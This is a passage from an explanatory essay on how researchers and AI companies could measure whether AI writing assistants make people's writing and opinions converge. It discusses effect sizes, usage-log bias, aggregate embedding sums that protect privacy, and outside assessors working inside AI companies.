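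Collecting more letters can't show whether the 0.001 rise in similarity matters. That requires measuring how the rise affects people, for instance by having applicants repair bicycles. It also helps to decide in advance on the smallest effect worth acting on. If the bicycle chain knew that its recruiters did no worse until similarity rose by 0.05, it could ignore a rise of 0.001, even if it were certain the rise was real.

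A large sample doesn't remove bias either. A chatbot company's logs contain only people who use the chatbot, so the company could use them to estimate the 0.51 very precisely but not to estimate the 0.42 at all. Comparing users with non-users would mix the assistant's effect with every other difference between the two groups. The company also may not see the final letter if the applicant pastes the draft into another program and rewrites half of it there.

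Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 percent of American conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. If the whole sample had been American, 0.01 percent would be about 25 conversations, and the true share would probably lie between 0.006 and 0.015 percent.

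Finding requests for voting advice in only a small share of conversations is good evidence that people rarely ask Claude for it, but little evidence about whether Claude's users are coming to agree about politics. A conversation about rent control can change someone's mind even if nobody mentions voting, and the autocomplete experiments moved people's opinions even though nobody had asked for advice. A small share can also involve many people, since 0.01 percent of 100 million conversations is 10,000.

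### What outsiders can't see

Anyone with access to a model can measure its output. For *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (2026), the independent researcher Parham Pourdavood gave Claude Sonnet 55 questions from the World Values Survey on which countries differ widely, both directly and as requests for advice, and compared its answers with those of people in 90 countries. Such a test can show whose values the advice resembles, but not how many people in any of those countries ask for it or follow it.

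Outsiders can also pay people to take part in experiments, or compare texts that are already public. But they don't have records of what people typed in ordinary use, how much of the answer they kept, or whether the same person was using more of it a year later. They also don't know which version of a model each user had on which day. That information would be especially useful because a company that gives a new version to a random tenth of its users has unintentionally run a good experiment on convergence.

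Companies have a good reason not to hand over their users' text, since a cover letter contains a name, an address and a working life. But they could publish enough to measure convergence without releasing a single letter. Liu and Shu's shortcut needs only the number of texts in a group, n, and the sum of their scaled embeddings, s. The same figures also give the average similarity between two groups, A and B, which is

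(s_A · s_B) / (n_A × n_B).

An outsider could use the sums for four groups (first-language and second-language writers, each with and without the assistant) to recalculate every similarity score in the cover-letter study except the one for unrelated jobs. With thousands of people in each group, a sum would reveal very little about any one of them. The company would have to name the embedding model and use texts of similar length. Like averages, the sums couldn't show whether the letters had formed a few tight clusters.

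The alternative is to let outside researchers work inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems, with protocols for on-site work, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessments concern safety, but the same arrangement would suit a study of convergence. An assessor inside the company could compare users who received a new version early with those who received it late, and publish the result without publishing anyone's letters. She would still need data from outside the company to find out whether recruiters were choosing worse mechanics.
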